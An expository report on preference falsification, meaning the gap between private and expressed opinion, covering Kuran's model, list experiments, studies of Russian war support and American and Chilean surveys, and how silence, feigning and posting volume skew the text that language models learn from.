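# Preference falsification in training data and what language models learn about public opinion

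## Private opinion, expressed opinion and what a training corpus records

Preference falsification occurs when perceived social pressure leads people to state preferences they do not hold. The economist Timur Kuran introduced the term in *Chameleon voters and public choice* (1987), and social scientists have since used the idea to explain why disliked governments can look secure until shortly before they fall. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote where others could read it, and researchers now ask these models what the public thinks. If people write one thing and think another, a model trained on their writing may be wrong about what they think.

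In this report, private opinion is what people would say they think if no one could ever link the answer to them. Expressed opinion is what they say or write where others can see it. Kuran reserves the phrase "public opinion" for the distribution of expressed opinion across a society. Survey opinion is what people answer when a pollster asks them directly. It lies somewhere between private and expressed opinion, since a pollster is also an audience. A second-order belief is what a person believes other people think.

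### One question, four answers

In *Solid support or secret dissent?*, Chapkovski and Schaub (2022) surveyed 3,000 Russians online about the war in Ukraine during the first months of the invasion. When asked directly, 71% said they supported the war. A list experiment, which estimates how many people hold a view without revealing any one person's answer, put support at 61%. The 71% is survey opinion, while the 61% is an estimate of private opinion, though only among people willing to fill in an online questionnaire about the war.

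Public writing looked far more lopsided. For Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Armchair peacekeepers* (2023), journalists searched VK, Russia's largest social network, for posts with pro-war or anti-war hashtags by users who listed Russia as their country of residence. Between February 2022 and February 2023 they found 248,313 pro-war posts and 20,448 anti-war posts, so 92% of the total were pro-war.

That 92% is a share of posts, not people, and it covers only posts whose writers cared enough to add a hashtag. *Opponents and proponents of the war in Ukraine in Russian social media* (2023) describes how new laws against public anti-war statements pushed many opponents of the war to leave VK or erase signs of their views from it. Novaya Gazeta Europe adds that supporters of the war used VK more after the authorities blocked Facebook and Instagram. Russian social media text downloaded in 2023 would reflect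 these changes, but nothing in it would distinguish people who had changed their minds from those who had gone quiet or left the network.

The fourth answer comes from a telephone survey of 1,977 Russian adults in the summer of 2023. *Between 'Spiral of Silence' and 'Jumping on the Bandwagon'* (Zvonovsky and Khodykin, 2024) again found that 71% supported the war, with 20% opposed. Only 56% said that most of their close acquaintances, relatives and colleagues supported it, while 27% described an even split and 13% a majority against. These answers are second-order beliefs about respondents' own circles, not about the nation, and the way supporters and opponents cluster among friends could produce part of the gap. Zvonovsky and Khodykin thought it more probable that opponents refuse to talk to pollsters more often, or that respondents give the approved answer about themselves and speak more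 freely about their friends, but they had no satisfactory way to test either explanation.

The answer is therefore 61%, 71%, 92% or 56%, depending on what is counted. The samples and dates differ, so the gaps between these figures are only rough. Surveys alone also give different figures. *Train, Inner Circle, Kremlin* (Zvonovsky, Khodykin and Rogov, 2025) reported a February 2025 survey whose question explicitly offered "unsure" and "do not want to answer" as options. In that survey, 52% declared support, 11% declared opposition and 37% took no clear position.

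### Kuran's account of the choice

In Kuran's theory, a person's private preference is the position they would take in a secret ballot, and their public preference is the position they convey to others. People falsify their preferences when they gain more by doing so than they lose. Kuran concluded in the 1987 article that a policy with few private advocates can therefore attract strong public support.

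In his 1995 book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*, Kuran describes three kinds of utility that people weigh when choosing what opinion to express. Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, list them as intrinsic utility (what the person gains from the outcome itself), reputational utility (the net reward or punishment from others for the stated view) and expressive utility (the satisfaction of being candid). Rasmusen (1996), in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, gives a numerical example. On a policy scale from 0 to 100, someone wants 30, would feel most honest saying 30, and would earn the most approval by saying 70. He may say 30 if he cares little about his reputation, or 70 if he cares little about candour and doesn't expect his answer to affect the result, but most likely he will say something in between.

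For most public questions the first part drops out, because one voice among millions has almost no effect on the outcome. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, therefore works with the other two. Let 0 stand for the government's programme and 1 for the opposition's, let *x* be the private preference and *y* the public one. The person chooses *y* to maximise

V(y | x) = R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|).

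R is the reputational reward, and it grows with the share of people who already back the same side in public. N is the utility from integrity, and it grows as the stated view comes closer to the private one. Kuran assumes, to keep things simple, that everyone ends up siding with one camp or the other. If a person expects a share S of the population to back the opposition, and f and F are the rewards for siding with the government and the opposition, then she speaks for the opposition when

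N(x) − N(1 − x) > f(1 − S) − F(S).

On the left is the extra comfort of backing the side she leans toward. On the right is the government camp's advantage in handing out approval. Suppose, purely for illustration, that N is ten times the number in its brackets. Someone at *x* = 0.8 then has 8 − 2 = 6 on the left. If the government's advantage is 5 she speaks for the opposition; if it is 7 she praises the government, and her private view is the same in both cases. A neighbour at 0.9 has 8 on the left and would speak out even at 7. People who write against the prevailing pressure therefore tend to be those with the strongest views or the greatest dislike of pretending. (Since the right-hand side shrinks as S grows, a few defections can also set off many more.)

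The public record contains only expressed opinion, *y*, and very different distributions of private opinion, *x*, can produce the same *y*. In one of Kuran's worked cases, a fifth of the population, weighted by influence, leans privately toward the opposition. In another, a fifth privately wants the opposition's full programme. In both cases, zero public support for the opposition can sustain itself, and a complete archive of what people said publicly would then show the same unanimity. To infer *x* from *y*, a reader needs outside information about how strong the pressure was and which way it pushed.

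People may also falsify their preferences in ways that hurt the government. Kuran (1990), in *Private and Public Preferences*, notes that a person may join an anti-government riot because standing aside looks dangerous, so joining does not necessarily mean that they want a new government. Social pressure does not always make statements milder, either. Rasmusen objects that in small groups a single speech can be decisive, and that someone who hopes to change the result may exaggerate. He also doubts that many people care much about candour. These objections to the psychology are fair, but they make it even harder to infer private views from public statements.

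### Silence, misjudgement and persuasion

Several other processes can separate the written record from private opinion, or appear to, and they leave different traces in text.

Self-censorship is staying silent about a view because of perceived social pressure. Unlike preference falsification, it adds no misleading statement to the record. The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann set out the best-known theory of such silence in *The Spiral of Silence* (1974). She argued that people fear isolation, so they watch which views are gaining ground. Those who think their side is winning talk freely, while those who think it is losing go quiet. The losing view then seems rarer than it is, which makes its remaining holders more reluctant to voice it.

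Noelle-Neumann tested this by asking West Germans to imagine a long train journey and say whether they would discuss a controversial subject with the other passengers. Among respondents in August 1972 who expected socialism to establish itself in the country, 229 welcomed the prospect and 388 thought it a danger. Of those who welcomed it, 53% would have joined the conversation, compared with 28% of those who thought it a danger. That is about 121 people and 109 people respectively, so those who feared socialism made up 63% of these respondents but only 47% of the people willing to talk. The gap in willingness appeared both among people interested in politics and among those who were not. On two of her topics, however, minorities of 17 to 25% were at least as ready to talk as the majority, and she concluded that a long struggle can leave a hard core who no longer mind isolation.

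The same test in Russia shows how much silence can distort expressed opinion even when nobody lies. In the February 2025 survey, Zvonovsky and colleagues found that 43% of the war's declared supporters would argue with a fellow passenger who held the opposite view, compared with 25% of its declared opponents. Supporters outnumbered opponents 4.7 to 1 in the poll, but would outnumber them 8 to 1 among those willing to argue. Both studies measured what people told an interviewer they would do, which may differ from what they do on a train or online.

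Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many people misjudge what most others in their group privately think. Ross and Wang trace the concept to work by Katz and colleagues in 1931, where it referred to mistaken beliefs about how common some behaviour was, and they complain that later writers have blurred it with preference falsification. Either can occur without the other. A Russian who praises the war to avoid prosecution may know exactly how many of his neighbours agree with him, and a student can overestimate how much other students drink (a standard example in this literature) without anyone having lied. The two often occur together, since widespread falsification gives people bad evidence about what others think. The Russian figures do not show a simple case of this, however. Respondents described their own circles as more divided than the poll results, which would be surprising if they took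 one-sided public writing at face value.

A person who pretends to favour a policy usually has to give reasons. Kuran calls misrepresenting what one knows under social pressure "knowledge falsification". Someone who privately doubts trade quotas but wants to pass as a supporter will repeat facts and arguments in favour of quotas and keep quiet about the evidence against them. This may distort a text corpus more than false statements of support do, because a statement of support takes one sentence and its justification can fill a page.

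Persuasion can also lead people to write the same sentences, but people who have been persuaded would vote the same way in a secret ballot. Rasmusen gives the example of diners in a Korean restaurant who let one of the party choose the dishes because they trust that person's judgement more than their own. In Russia, the sociologist Sasha Kappinen told Novaya Gazeta Europe that many later supporters of the war spent its first weeks in shock and only gradually found a justification they could live with. If Kappinen is right, part of the growth in pro-war writing reflects a real change of mind, and pretence does not explain the whole gap between 61% and 92%. Kuran also allows, as Ross and Wang note, that people who keep voicing a false preference sometimes adopt it.

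### From text to model

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, given the text so far. Developers first train it on a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text that typically includes web pages, books, news and forum posts. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that came next at each position, by lowering the average of −log p(next word | preceding words) over the corpus. For any preceding text, that average is lowest when the probability the model assigns to each next word equals the frequency with which that word follows the text in the corpus.

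A language model learns how often text appears in its training corpus, which contains fifty examples from a user who posts fifty times and none from a user who keeps quiet. If nine in ten sentences with a certain opening go on to praise a war, the correct prediction after that opening is a 90% chance of praise, whatever the population thinks.

But sentences usually come with context. The name of a newspaper, a hashtag or the phrase "in an anonymous survey" all change which words are likely to come next, so a model predicts better by using them. Corpora also contain poll reports, studies of self-censorship and memoirs by people who once kept their views to themselves. A model may therefore learn a good deal about who says what to whom. However, training rewards a correct estimate of the percentage of people who privately hold an opinion only where some text states that percentage.

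After pretraining, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant through further training, called post-training, often using human ratings of its answers. This training rewards answers that people judge helpful and appropriate, which is a different goal from describing a population accurately. It can change how a model talks about contested subjects without adding any information about what the public believes.

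The first question is whether the text used to train models over-represents performed views, and if so by how much. The second is whether a model's estimate of what a population thinks inherits that error. The answer to the first does not settle the second, because a model trained on a skewed corpus might still correct for the skew if the corpus contains enough evidence about it. A model trained on a balanced corpus might also become inaccurate in post-training.

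Any test of the second question has to specify which of three easily confused model outputs it examines. If researchers ask a chatbot whether it supports the war, the reply is the model's own stated opinion, which post-training may have shaped heavily or replaced with a refusal. They can instead instruct it to answer as a 50-year-old engineer from Samara, repeat this for a thousand invented respondents and add up the answers. This method, called silicon sampling, produces an imitation of survey respondents. Or they can ask what percentage of Russian adults support the war. The same model could decline the first request, produce 85% support on the second and answer "71%" to the third because a news report in its training data gave that figure. The last answer would match survey opinion exactly, but it would be ten points higher than the estimate of private support from Chapkovski and Schaub's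 list experiment.

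## Measuring the gap between what people think and what they say

Political scientists mostly use list experiments to estimate private opinion. This method produced the 61% figure for Russian support for the war. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) reviewed three decades of these studies and found that most gaps between direct answers and list estimates are modest, and that many of the experiments were too small to measure them well.

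### How a list experiment works

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people support a policy that is respectable to support. She randomly splits 2,000 people into two groups of 1,000. People in the control group read four harmless statements and report how many apply to them, but not which. People in the treatment group do the same with those four statements plus a fifth, "I support the policy". Someone in the treatment group who answers "three" doesn't reveal whether the fifth statement is one of the three. If the control group averages 2.00 and the treatment group 2.25, the extra 0.25 must come from the fifth statement, because the random split made the groups alike in other respects. About 25% of people therefore support the policy.

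If 40% say yes when she asks directly, the gap between survey opinion and this estimate of private opinion is 15 points. Both numbers have sampling error, but the list estimate has far more. When individual counts have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or about 0.045. The 95% margin of error is roughly twice that, about 9 points, so true private support could plausibly be from 16% to 34%.

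Blair and colleagues illustrate the method with a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the country's 2007 election. The control group heard four statements about the campaign, such as one about politicians putting up posters nearby. One treatment group also heard a statement about receiving money from a party or politician, and another heard one about voting for a party or politician because of such money. The average counts were 1.73 in the control group, 1.93 in the first treatment group and 1.96 in the second. The differences from the control group suggest that about 20% of respondents received money and about 23% voted because of it. Direct questions gave a similar figure for receiving money but a clearly lower one for being influenced by it, so respondents seem to have been willing to admit receiving money but reluctant to admit that it affected their vote.

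The Kenyan figures also show the method's main weakness, which is imprecision. Nobody can vote for a party because of its money without receiving any, so the share of people who voted for that reason cannot really be larger than the share who received money. But each estimate has a margin of error of about ten points, which is more than enough to put them in the wrong order.

### How the method fails

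A list experiment works only if two assumptions hold. The "no liars" assumption is that people in the treatment group count the sensitive statement truthfully. The "no design effects" assumption is that adding the sensitive statement does not change how people count the other four.

People may break the first assumption when an honest count would expose them. Answering "five" reveals that the sensitive statement applies, so someone to whom all five statements apply may say "four" instead. If 5% of the treatment group did this in the example above, the estimate would fall from 25% to 20%. Where the approved answer is yes, a count of zero is revealing. An opponent of a war to whom none of the other statements applied would disclose their opposition by answering honestly. Researchers try to avoid both problems by mixing common and rare items, so that few people have a count at either extreme.

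Careless answers cause a different error. People who give the same number whichever list they see add nothing to the difference between the groups, so they pull the estimate toward zero. People who pick a number at random average 2.0 on a four-item list and 2.5 on a five-item list, a difference of 0.5, so they pull the estimate toward 50%. Respondents may also misread the task. In *Measuring the Sources of Taste-Based Discrimination Using List Experiments*, Listo, Muñoz and Sansone (2025) mention a Mexican study in which fewer people appeared to prefer working with a straight person when the list method was used than when they were asked directly, the opposite of what one would expect. The Mexican researchers suspected that people had misunderstood the question.

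Blair and colleagues had enough information to run a statistical check for design effects on 166 list experiments, and 160 passed. This is reassuring, though they point out that researchers whose experiments failed may never have published them. List experiments also cannot detect prejudices that people don't admit to themselves, because people will leave these out of their count.

Randomised response, an older method, protects people by adding chance to each answer. In one version, each respondent privately flips a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 62.5% say yes, 50 points come from the coin and 12.5 from the half who answered truthfully, so 25% hold the view. With 2,000 respondents, the margin of error is about 4 points. The method requires people who flip heads to say "yes" even when that answer is embarrassing.

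### The price of privacy

The noise in a list experiment comes mostly from the harmless statements. With the sample split evenly, Blair and colleagues give the variance of the estimate as

[π(1 − π) + 4·V(Y) + 4·cov(Y, D)] / (N − 1).

Here π is the share of people who hold the sensitive view, N is the number of respondents, Y is the number of harmless statements that apply to a person, and D is 1 for people who hold the view and 0 for everyone else. In past studies, V(Y) averaged 0.75 and the covariance of Y and D averaged 0.025. If half of the population holds the view, the numerator is 0.25 + 3.00 + 0.10, and variation in the harmless items accounts for nine-tenths of it. With 2,000 respondents, the standard error is 4.1 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for a direct question. The variance is therefore about 14 times as large, so the list would need 28,000 respondents to be as precise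 as a direct question put to 2,000.

Whether the list experiment's extra variance is worth accepting depends on how much people misreport. The typical error of an estimate is the square root of the sum of its squared bias and its variance. In the opening example, the direct question is off by about 15 points however many people answer it, while the list is typically off by 4 or 5. If people overstated their support by only 3 points, though, the direct question would typically be off by 3.2 and would be the better measure. According to the *Errata* to the review, a list experiment with 1,000 respondents is the better choice only if the direct question's bias exceeds 5.6 points. With 2,000 respondents, the threshold is 3.9 points.

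Proving that people misreport at all takes even more data. A study with 1,000 respondents has an 80% chance of detecting a bias only if the bias exceeds 16 points. Comparing groups is harder still, since a list experiment with 2,000 people can reliably show that two groups differ in their private views only if the true difference exceeds 20 points. Blair and colleagues judged that a direct question would probably have come closer to the truth in 98 of the 264 experiments they analysed. Only 59 were large enough both to improve on a direct question and to demonstrate a bias reliably.

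A double list experiment halves the variance by giving every respondent two lists, one of which includes the sensitive statement. Researchers can also use a secret ballot, or play the questions through headphones, without losing precision. Both methods reassure people who worry about the interviewer or a listening relative, but not people who fear that the authorities will later link the answers to their names.

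### How large the gaps are

Blair and colleagues searched for every list experiment up to the end of 2017 and found 487. They analysed the 264 whose researchers had predicted the direction of the bias and for which they could get both a direct and a list estimate. The table gives the average difference between the two estimates, in percentage points. A positive number means that more people claimed the attitude or behaviour when asked directly.

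| Topic | Predicted bias | Direct minus list | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian governments | over-reporting | +14 | +7 to +21 | 21 |
| Opposition to authoritarian governments | under-reporting | −8 | −16 to 0 | 13 |
| Vote buying | under-reporting | −8 | −13 to −4 | 19 |
| Voter turnout | over-reporting | +7 | −1 to +14 | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | under-reporting | +4 | −2 to +9 | 9 |
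| Religious prejudice | under-reporting | −1 | −7 to +4 | 12 |
| Prejudice over sexual orientation | under-reporting | −1 | −8 to +6 | 16 |
| Tolerance over sexual orientation | over-reporting | −2 | −19 to +14 | 5 |

The results for prejudice surprised Blair and colleagues. They concluded that either the lists did not make people feel safe enough to be candid, or people really do hold the views they report. The data do not show which explanation is right, and small biases remain possible. On the most cautious reading, the averages rule out a typical bias of 10 or 15 points on most topics. Individual studies can still be far from the average. For support for authoritarian governments, the predicted range for a new study is −14 to +42 points.

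Turnout is unusual because researchers can check survey answers against official records. In the first American National Election Study, in 1952, 74% of respondents said they had voted, while official turnout was 63%. The list experiments suggest that embarrassment explains only part of such gaps, and some people may misremember. A gap between survey answers and the truth is therefore not always evidence of social pressure.

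Much larger gaps appear in Populace's *Social Pressure Index* (2024), which applied list experiments to 64 statements about American life. Populace, a think tank in Massachusetts, collected more than 19,000 responses through the pollster YouGov in May and June 2024. When asked directly, 22% of Americans said they trusted the government to tell them the truth, but the list estimate was 4%. Agreement that "we live in a mostly fair society" was 37% in direct answers and 7% in the list estimate, and support for defunding the police was 18% and 2%. Support for the Black Lives Matter movement was higher in the list estimate (58%) than in direct answers (48%). The two methods nearly agreed on the share who thought the country was headed in the wrong direction, at 65% and 69%.

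The direct answers that Populace calls "public" opinion are what people told a polling company. Nobody measured what the same people say to their neighbours or post online, where the gap between what they say and what they privately think could be larger or smaller.

In the studies that Blair and colleagues reviewed, over-reporting averaged 12 points across all topics, and they would expect half of new studies to find between 3 and 20 points. The 16-point gap on defunding the police and the 18-point gap on trust in government are within that range. The 30-point gap on fairness is well above it, though still possible. But many of the reviewed studies of over-reporting were about authoritarian governments, where an honest answer can be dangerous, and it is odd that Americans would misreport their views on social fairness more than people in those countries misreport support for their rulers.

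Another of Populace's results may reflect something besides social pressure. When asked directly, 19% of Americans agreed that women's gains have come at the expense of men, while the list estimate was 11%. Populace infers that younger Americans feel pressure to lament men's losses. A simpler possibility is that some people agree with any statement in a survey, which would inflate direct agreement with unpopular statements across the political spectrum. This cannot explain the Black Lives Matter result, where direct agreement was lower than the list estimate, so it accounts for at most some of the gaps.

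Populace's comparisons between groups need more caution than its national figures. For example, it reports that 34% of people in households earning over $150,000 say they trust the government, but only 3% privately do. Splitting a sample by income or party means each estimate is based on far fewer people, and with 64 statements and many groups, some large gaps will appear by chance.

In Chile, Listo and colleagues found substantial misreporting on a topic where the average gap in earlier studies was close to zero. They ran double list experiments on a large, nationally representative online sample, using three statements about feeling comfortable with a gay man as an employee, a co-worker or a supermarket cashier. They then asked about the same situations directly. People under-reported their discomfort by 15 to 23 points, most of all about supervising a gay employee. Blair and colleagues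 had predicted that gaps in new studies of this kind of prejudice would fall between −22 and +20 points, so the Chilean results are near or just beyond the edge of that range.

Several things could account for this. The questions concerned personal comfort in a specific situation, and Chileans may find it easier to support gay rights in general than to imagine supervising a gay employee. The larger sample and double lists should also have given more precise estimates than most earlier studies. But careless answers could exaggerate the gap, because most people accept the sensitive statement. If 80% of people were comfortable and a tenth of respondents gave the same number whichever list they saw, the estimate would be only 72%.

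Listo and colleagues also compared the answers with behaviour. Before a lottery for about $100, they asked participants how much of the prize they would give to a local group promoting LGBTQ+ equality. Those who chose to give nothing were less comfortable with gay colleagues according to the lists, and misreported more. This makes it less likely that the gap is a quirk of the method.

### Changing the audience

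An experiment can also vary who will see the answers. Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, did this with students at two University of California campuses. He told a randomly chosen half that their answers would remain completely anonymous. He told the rest that about 200 fellow students would see their individual answers, and reminded them that the university's system already had their names. In the last of three waves, the screen displayed the student's first and last name. The experiment thus compares anonymous answers, which should be close to private opinion, with opinions expressed to a modest audience.

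Between 2019 and 2023, a total of 1,699 students rated their agreement with each statement from 0 to 10. The table, drawn from the study's online appendix, gives the private group's average rating and how much closer the public group was to the answer that students considered more acceptable on campus. For the statements on deportation and blackface, that answer was to disagree.

| Statement | Private average | Shift in public | Standard error |
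|---|---|---|---|
| Racial microaggressions are an important problem here | 5.99 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Remove all Confederate statues | 6.43 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Pay reparations for slavery | 5.87 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Allow blackface at Halloween | 1.58 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Require trigger warnings in class | 6.07 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Require professors to use preferred pronouns | 7.18 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Make sexual harassment training mandatory | 8.16 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
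| Deport people who immigrated illegally | 3.42 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

All eight shifts go in the expected direction, but only the one on microaggressions is clearly distinguishable from zero individually. They average 0.21 points. In the third wave, Braghieri found that Democrats and other students differed by an average of 1.8 points on the same statements in private, so an audience moved answers by about an eighth of the partisan difference. Answers to five uncontroversial questions, on topics such as import tariffs and school uniforms, barely changed.

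The estimated effect also fell as more data came in. In a 2021 working paper that covered only the first 320 students, Braghieri reported a shift of 0.24 standard deviations on an index of the sensitive answers. The shift is about 0.13 in the pooled data, based on the eight statements common to every wave.

In the first wave, Braghieri also asked students to write in their own words whether it would be acceptable to disrupt a controversial speaker's lecture. About 30% of the private group wrote that it would be, and the share was around 10 points higher in the public group. An answer containing the phrase "freedom of speech" was five times as likely to come from a student in the private group. Changing the audience therefore altered the reasons students wrote down as well as their ratings, and that kind of difference would carry over into a text corpus.

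### What "30 to 50 percent less informative" means

*Political Opinions Under Pressure*, Orlando's summary for Bocconi University, reports that public statements were 30 to 50 percent less informative than private ones. This figure, the best known from this research, measures lost information, not the size of the shift between private and public statements or the share of students who misrepresented their views.

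Braghieri could not observe what students really thought, so he used facts that should go along with it. One was political affiliation. Another was how much of a possible $100 prize each student would give to a charity working on a related cause, such as the inclusion of transgender women in women's sports. Students made the donation decision before learning whether their answers would be private or public, so the audience could not influence it. He then calculated how much a student's answers reveal about these facts, using a quantity called mutual information:

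I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))].

Here X is the answer and Y is, for example, the student's party. The quantity is zero if answers provide no information about party. If students are evenly split between two parties, it is one bit when the answer fully determines the party.

A small change in answers can remove much of the information they carry about party. Suppose half the students on a campus are Democrats, and in private 80% of Democrats and 20% of the others agree with a statement. A student's private answer carries 0.28 bits of information about whether the student is a Democrat. If Democrats answer the same way in public but agreement among the others rises to 35%, only 7.5% of all students have changed their answer, but the information falls by 44%, to 0.16 bits.

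Similarly, in the experiment's first wave, the answers of students who called themselves moderate or conservative differed much more between public and private than those of liberals, so the ideological gap was about one and a half times as large in private as in public. Public answers also made students' politics harder to predict. In the third wave, a statistical model comparing a random Democrat with a random non-Democrat would correctly identify the Democrat 82% of the time from private answers, compared with 75% from public ones.

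A reader who knows about the pressure can undo some kinds of distortion. If every student added two points to their real rating, the reader could subtract two and recover the real ratings. When some students exaggerate and others answer honestly, however, a public "8" may be a sincere 8 or an inflated 5, and no general correction can tell them apart. Braghieri attributes most of the information loss in the first wave to this mix of honest and inflated answers, and less of it to students converging on one approved answer. A reader might therefore still estimate a group's average private view fairly well, while learning much less about the individuals in it.

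### Misjudging what others think

Braghieri also studied whether students notice the distortion in their peers' public answers. Orlando reports that students tended to take these answers as authentic unless the researcher pointed out the role of social image. In an earlier version that explained the two conditions, students estimated the average distortion fairly well but did not know which students caused it. Most did not identify political ideology as the factor that mattered, and many wrongly expected white and male students to change their answers most.

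*Deliberative Discourse and Information Transmission Under Social Pressure* describes two online discussion experiments in which observers inferred the private opinions of potential speakers. The observers were most accurate when the social incentives were strongest, perhaps because obvious pressure puts people on their guard more than mild pressure does.

Misjudging the majority can have practical consequences. The standard modern example of pluralistic ignorance is a study of young men in Saudi Arabia by Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020). According to Braghieri's working paper, the men underestimated how many of their peers supported women's participation in the labour force. The researchers then told a randomly chosen group how popular the idea actually was, and married men who learned this became more willing to let their wives join the labour force. Because of the random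 selection, the change must have come from the corrected second-order belief.

The Chilean survey found a similar error alongside widespread misreporting. Respondents overstated their own comfort with gay employees and co-workers, yet they guessed that other Chileans were less comfortable than even the list experiments indicated. If they had taken what others say at face value, we would expect them to have overestimated that comfort. We therefore can't infer from preference falsification in a society which way its members will misjudge one another.

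### When to expect a gap

Blair and colleagues argue that people distort an answer only when four conditions hold together. They have in mind a person or institution, possibly themselves, that might judge or punish them. They believe this judge could find out or guess their answer. They think they know which answer the judge prefers. And they expect some harm, such as embarrassment, a fine or prison, if they give a different one.

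Questions about an authoritarian ruler can meet all four, and the review found the largest average gap on those questions. The ten-point difference between direct and list estimates of Russian support for the war is close to that average. In the American and Chilean surveys, the possible consequences are milder and the pattern is less regular. It is fairly easy to see why someone might hide discomfort with a gay colleague, but much harder to say who would punish an American for telling a polling company that society is unfair. This is another reason to be wary of Populace's 30-point gap.

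A small gap in the national average can also hide larger gaps in each party that partly cancel out. Populace estimated that 20% of Republicans said they supported Black Lives Matter when asked directly, but only 6% supported it privately. Among Democrats, 78% said they supported it and 93% did so privately. If these estimates are right, Republicans and Democrats misreported their views in opposite directions, and the ten-point national gap understates how many people did so.

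The gap can also change quickly while private opinion stays the same. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) found that Donald Trump's rise and 2016 election victory made people more willing to display anti-immigration attitudes publicly. They suggest that people learned from the election how common those attitudes already were. If so, anti-immigration writing could have become more frequent after 2016 without anyone changing their mind.

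## How opinions become text: silence, conformity and volume

A view enters a text corpus only when someone writes it down. Some people who hold it will say nothing, others may write it without believing it, and a few may write it hundreds of times. For two opposing views, A and B, the share of documents that express A is

share of A = W_A · d_A / (W_A · d_A + W_B · d_B).

W_A is the number of people who write A, counting both the holders of A who speak and any holders of B who pretend to hold A. They write an average of d_A documents each. W_B and d_B are the same quantities for B.

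In an invented town of 1,000 adults, 600 privately hold A and 400 privately hold B, but B is the respectable view. Of the people who hold A, 10% write A, 5% write B to fit in, and the rest write nothing. Of the people who hold B, 20% write B and the rest write nothing. Each person who writes A produces one document, and each who writes B produces three.

| What we count | For A | For B | A's share |
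|---|---|---|---|
| Private opinions | 600 people | 400 people | 60% |
| Sincere writers only | 60 people | 80 people | 43% |
| All writers, including those who feign B | 60 people | 110 people | 35% |
| Documents | 60 documents | 330 documents | 15% |

Silence halves the odds of A, feigning cuts them by roughly another quarter, and volume divides what remains by three. Because these effects multiply, three fairly ordinary differences are enough to turn a clear majority into a small minority. Only the ratios between the two sides affect A's share, so it would still be 15% if everyone in town wrote ten times as much.

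### Who is willing to speak

To measure silence and feigning, researchers need to know what people say in confidence as well as what they would say publicly. Morales and Samahita (2025), in *Conformity and Silence*, collected both in online experiments with 3,152 Americans in 2021 and 2023. Participants rated their agreement with two statements, one in favour of letting trans women compete in women's sports and one saying that many people are too sensitive about race. They then said whether the researchers could post their answer, with their name, on a public Twitter page. The ratings are survey opinion, and the second question measures people's willingness to turn it into expressed opinion. (The researchers never published any names, but only 13% of participants thought publication extremely unlikely.)

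Only 24% agreed to publish under their own name. About 40% of those with strongly liberal answers did, and moderates were the least willing. Conservative answers were more common in the sample, which deliberately included many independents, but those who gave them were more reluctant to publish. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, Morales and Samahita estimated that people at the conservative end of the scale were 17 percentage points less likely to publish than people at the liberal end. The gap was 22 points among Democrats and 7 points among Republicans, though the Republican gap could be due to chance.

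Fear explains only part of this. Participants with conservative views who refused to publish were more likely to mention backlash, while moderates were more likely to say that the issue did not interest them. Answers to survey questions about fear of backlash accounted for about a quarter of the ideological gap among Democrats and a third among independents. Those questions may miss some of the fear people feel, but much of the silence probably has other causes, such as lack of interest. Moderates who stay silent because they are uninterested are not censoring themselves, but their views are still missing from the corpus.

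To measure conformity, Morales and Samahita let some participants learn about the possible publication while they were still giving their opinions. This moved stated views 0.05 to the left on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to three in ten people moving one step on the seven-point scale they used. Relative to the spread of answers, the effect is about as large as the one Braghieri found among students. The result is fragile because it was statistically significant only after adjusting for participants' characteristics, and it came mostly from the second statement, when people had already seen the question about publishing.

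We can't tell from these results how many people feign a view. A shift of 0.05 could come from many people softening their answers or from a few reversing them, and only a reversal would add a writer to the other side in the formula. Most participants also refused to publish, so some of the adjusted answers would never have become public text.

Some participants read a reminder of the risks, a passage about "cancel culture" and people who had lost their jobs over something they posted. Their willingness to publish fell by about two points, which is within the range of chance, and their stated views did not change significantly either. Among these participants, the prospect of publication no longer moved answers to the left. Morales and Samahita suggest that the passage may have led some people to think about free speech and resist the pressure. They also point out that "cancel culture" was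 already a familiar topic, so participants may have learned little from the passage.

### Who writes the most

Van Bavel, quoted in Birchtree's *It's just a slice*, says that 10% of users produce roughly 97% of political tweets. People often make the broader claim that 10% of users write nearly all political content online. The University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026) puts the share at over 90% and connects it with the "funhouse mirror factory", a phrase from Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel's *Inside the funhouse mirror factory* (2024), which argues that norms on social media tend to be more extreme than norms offline.

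The 97% matches a finding in Pew Research Center's *National Politics on Twitter*. Pew followed 2,427 American adults with public Twitter accounts from June 2018 to June 2019 and used software to identify tweets about national politics. The figure therefore covers only one country and one platform around one election. Tweets on all subjects were less concentrated among a few users in Pew's data. The top 10% of users wrote 80% of these tweets, according to Next TV's *Survey*, and the top 25% wrote 97%, according to Social Media Today.

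If a tenth of users write 97% of political tweets, each writes on average about 300 times as many as each other user. Pew also asked participants what they thought of Donald Trump, then president. The last row of this table is 100% minus the other two rows.

| Opinion of Trump | Share of US public | Share of Twitter users | Share of political tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disapprove | 48% | 55% | 72% |
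| Strongly approve | 29% | 15% | 25% |
| Neither | 23% | 30% | 3% |

People without strong feelings about Trump wrote very few of the political tweets. His strongest critics outnumbered his strongest supporters by 1.7 to 1 among the public and 3.7 to 1 on Twitter, but wrote only 2.9 times as many political tweets. The supporters were less likely to be on Twitter, but those who used it wrote more political tweets on average than the critics did, which offset some of the imbalance. Pew compared people's survey answers with the number of political tweets they wrote, and did not measure what people said about Trump in those tweets.

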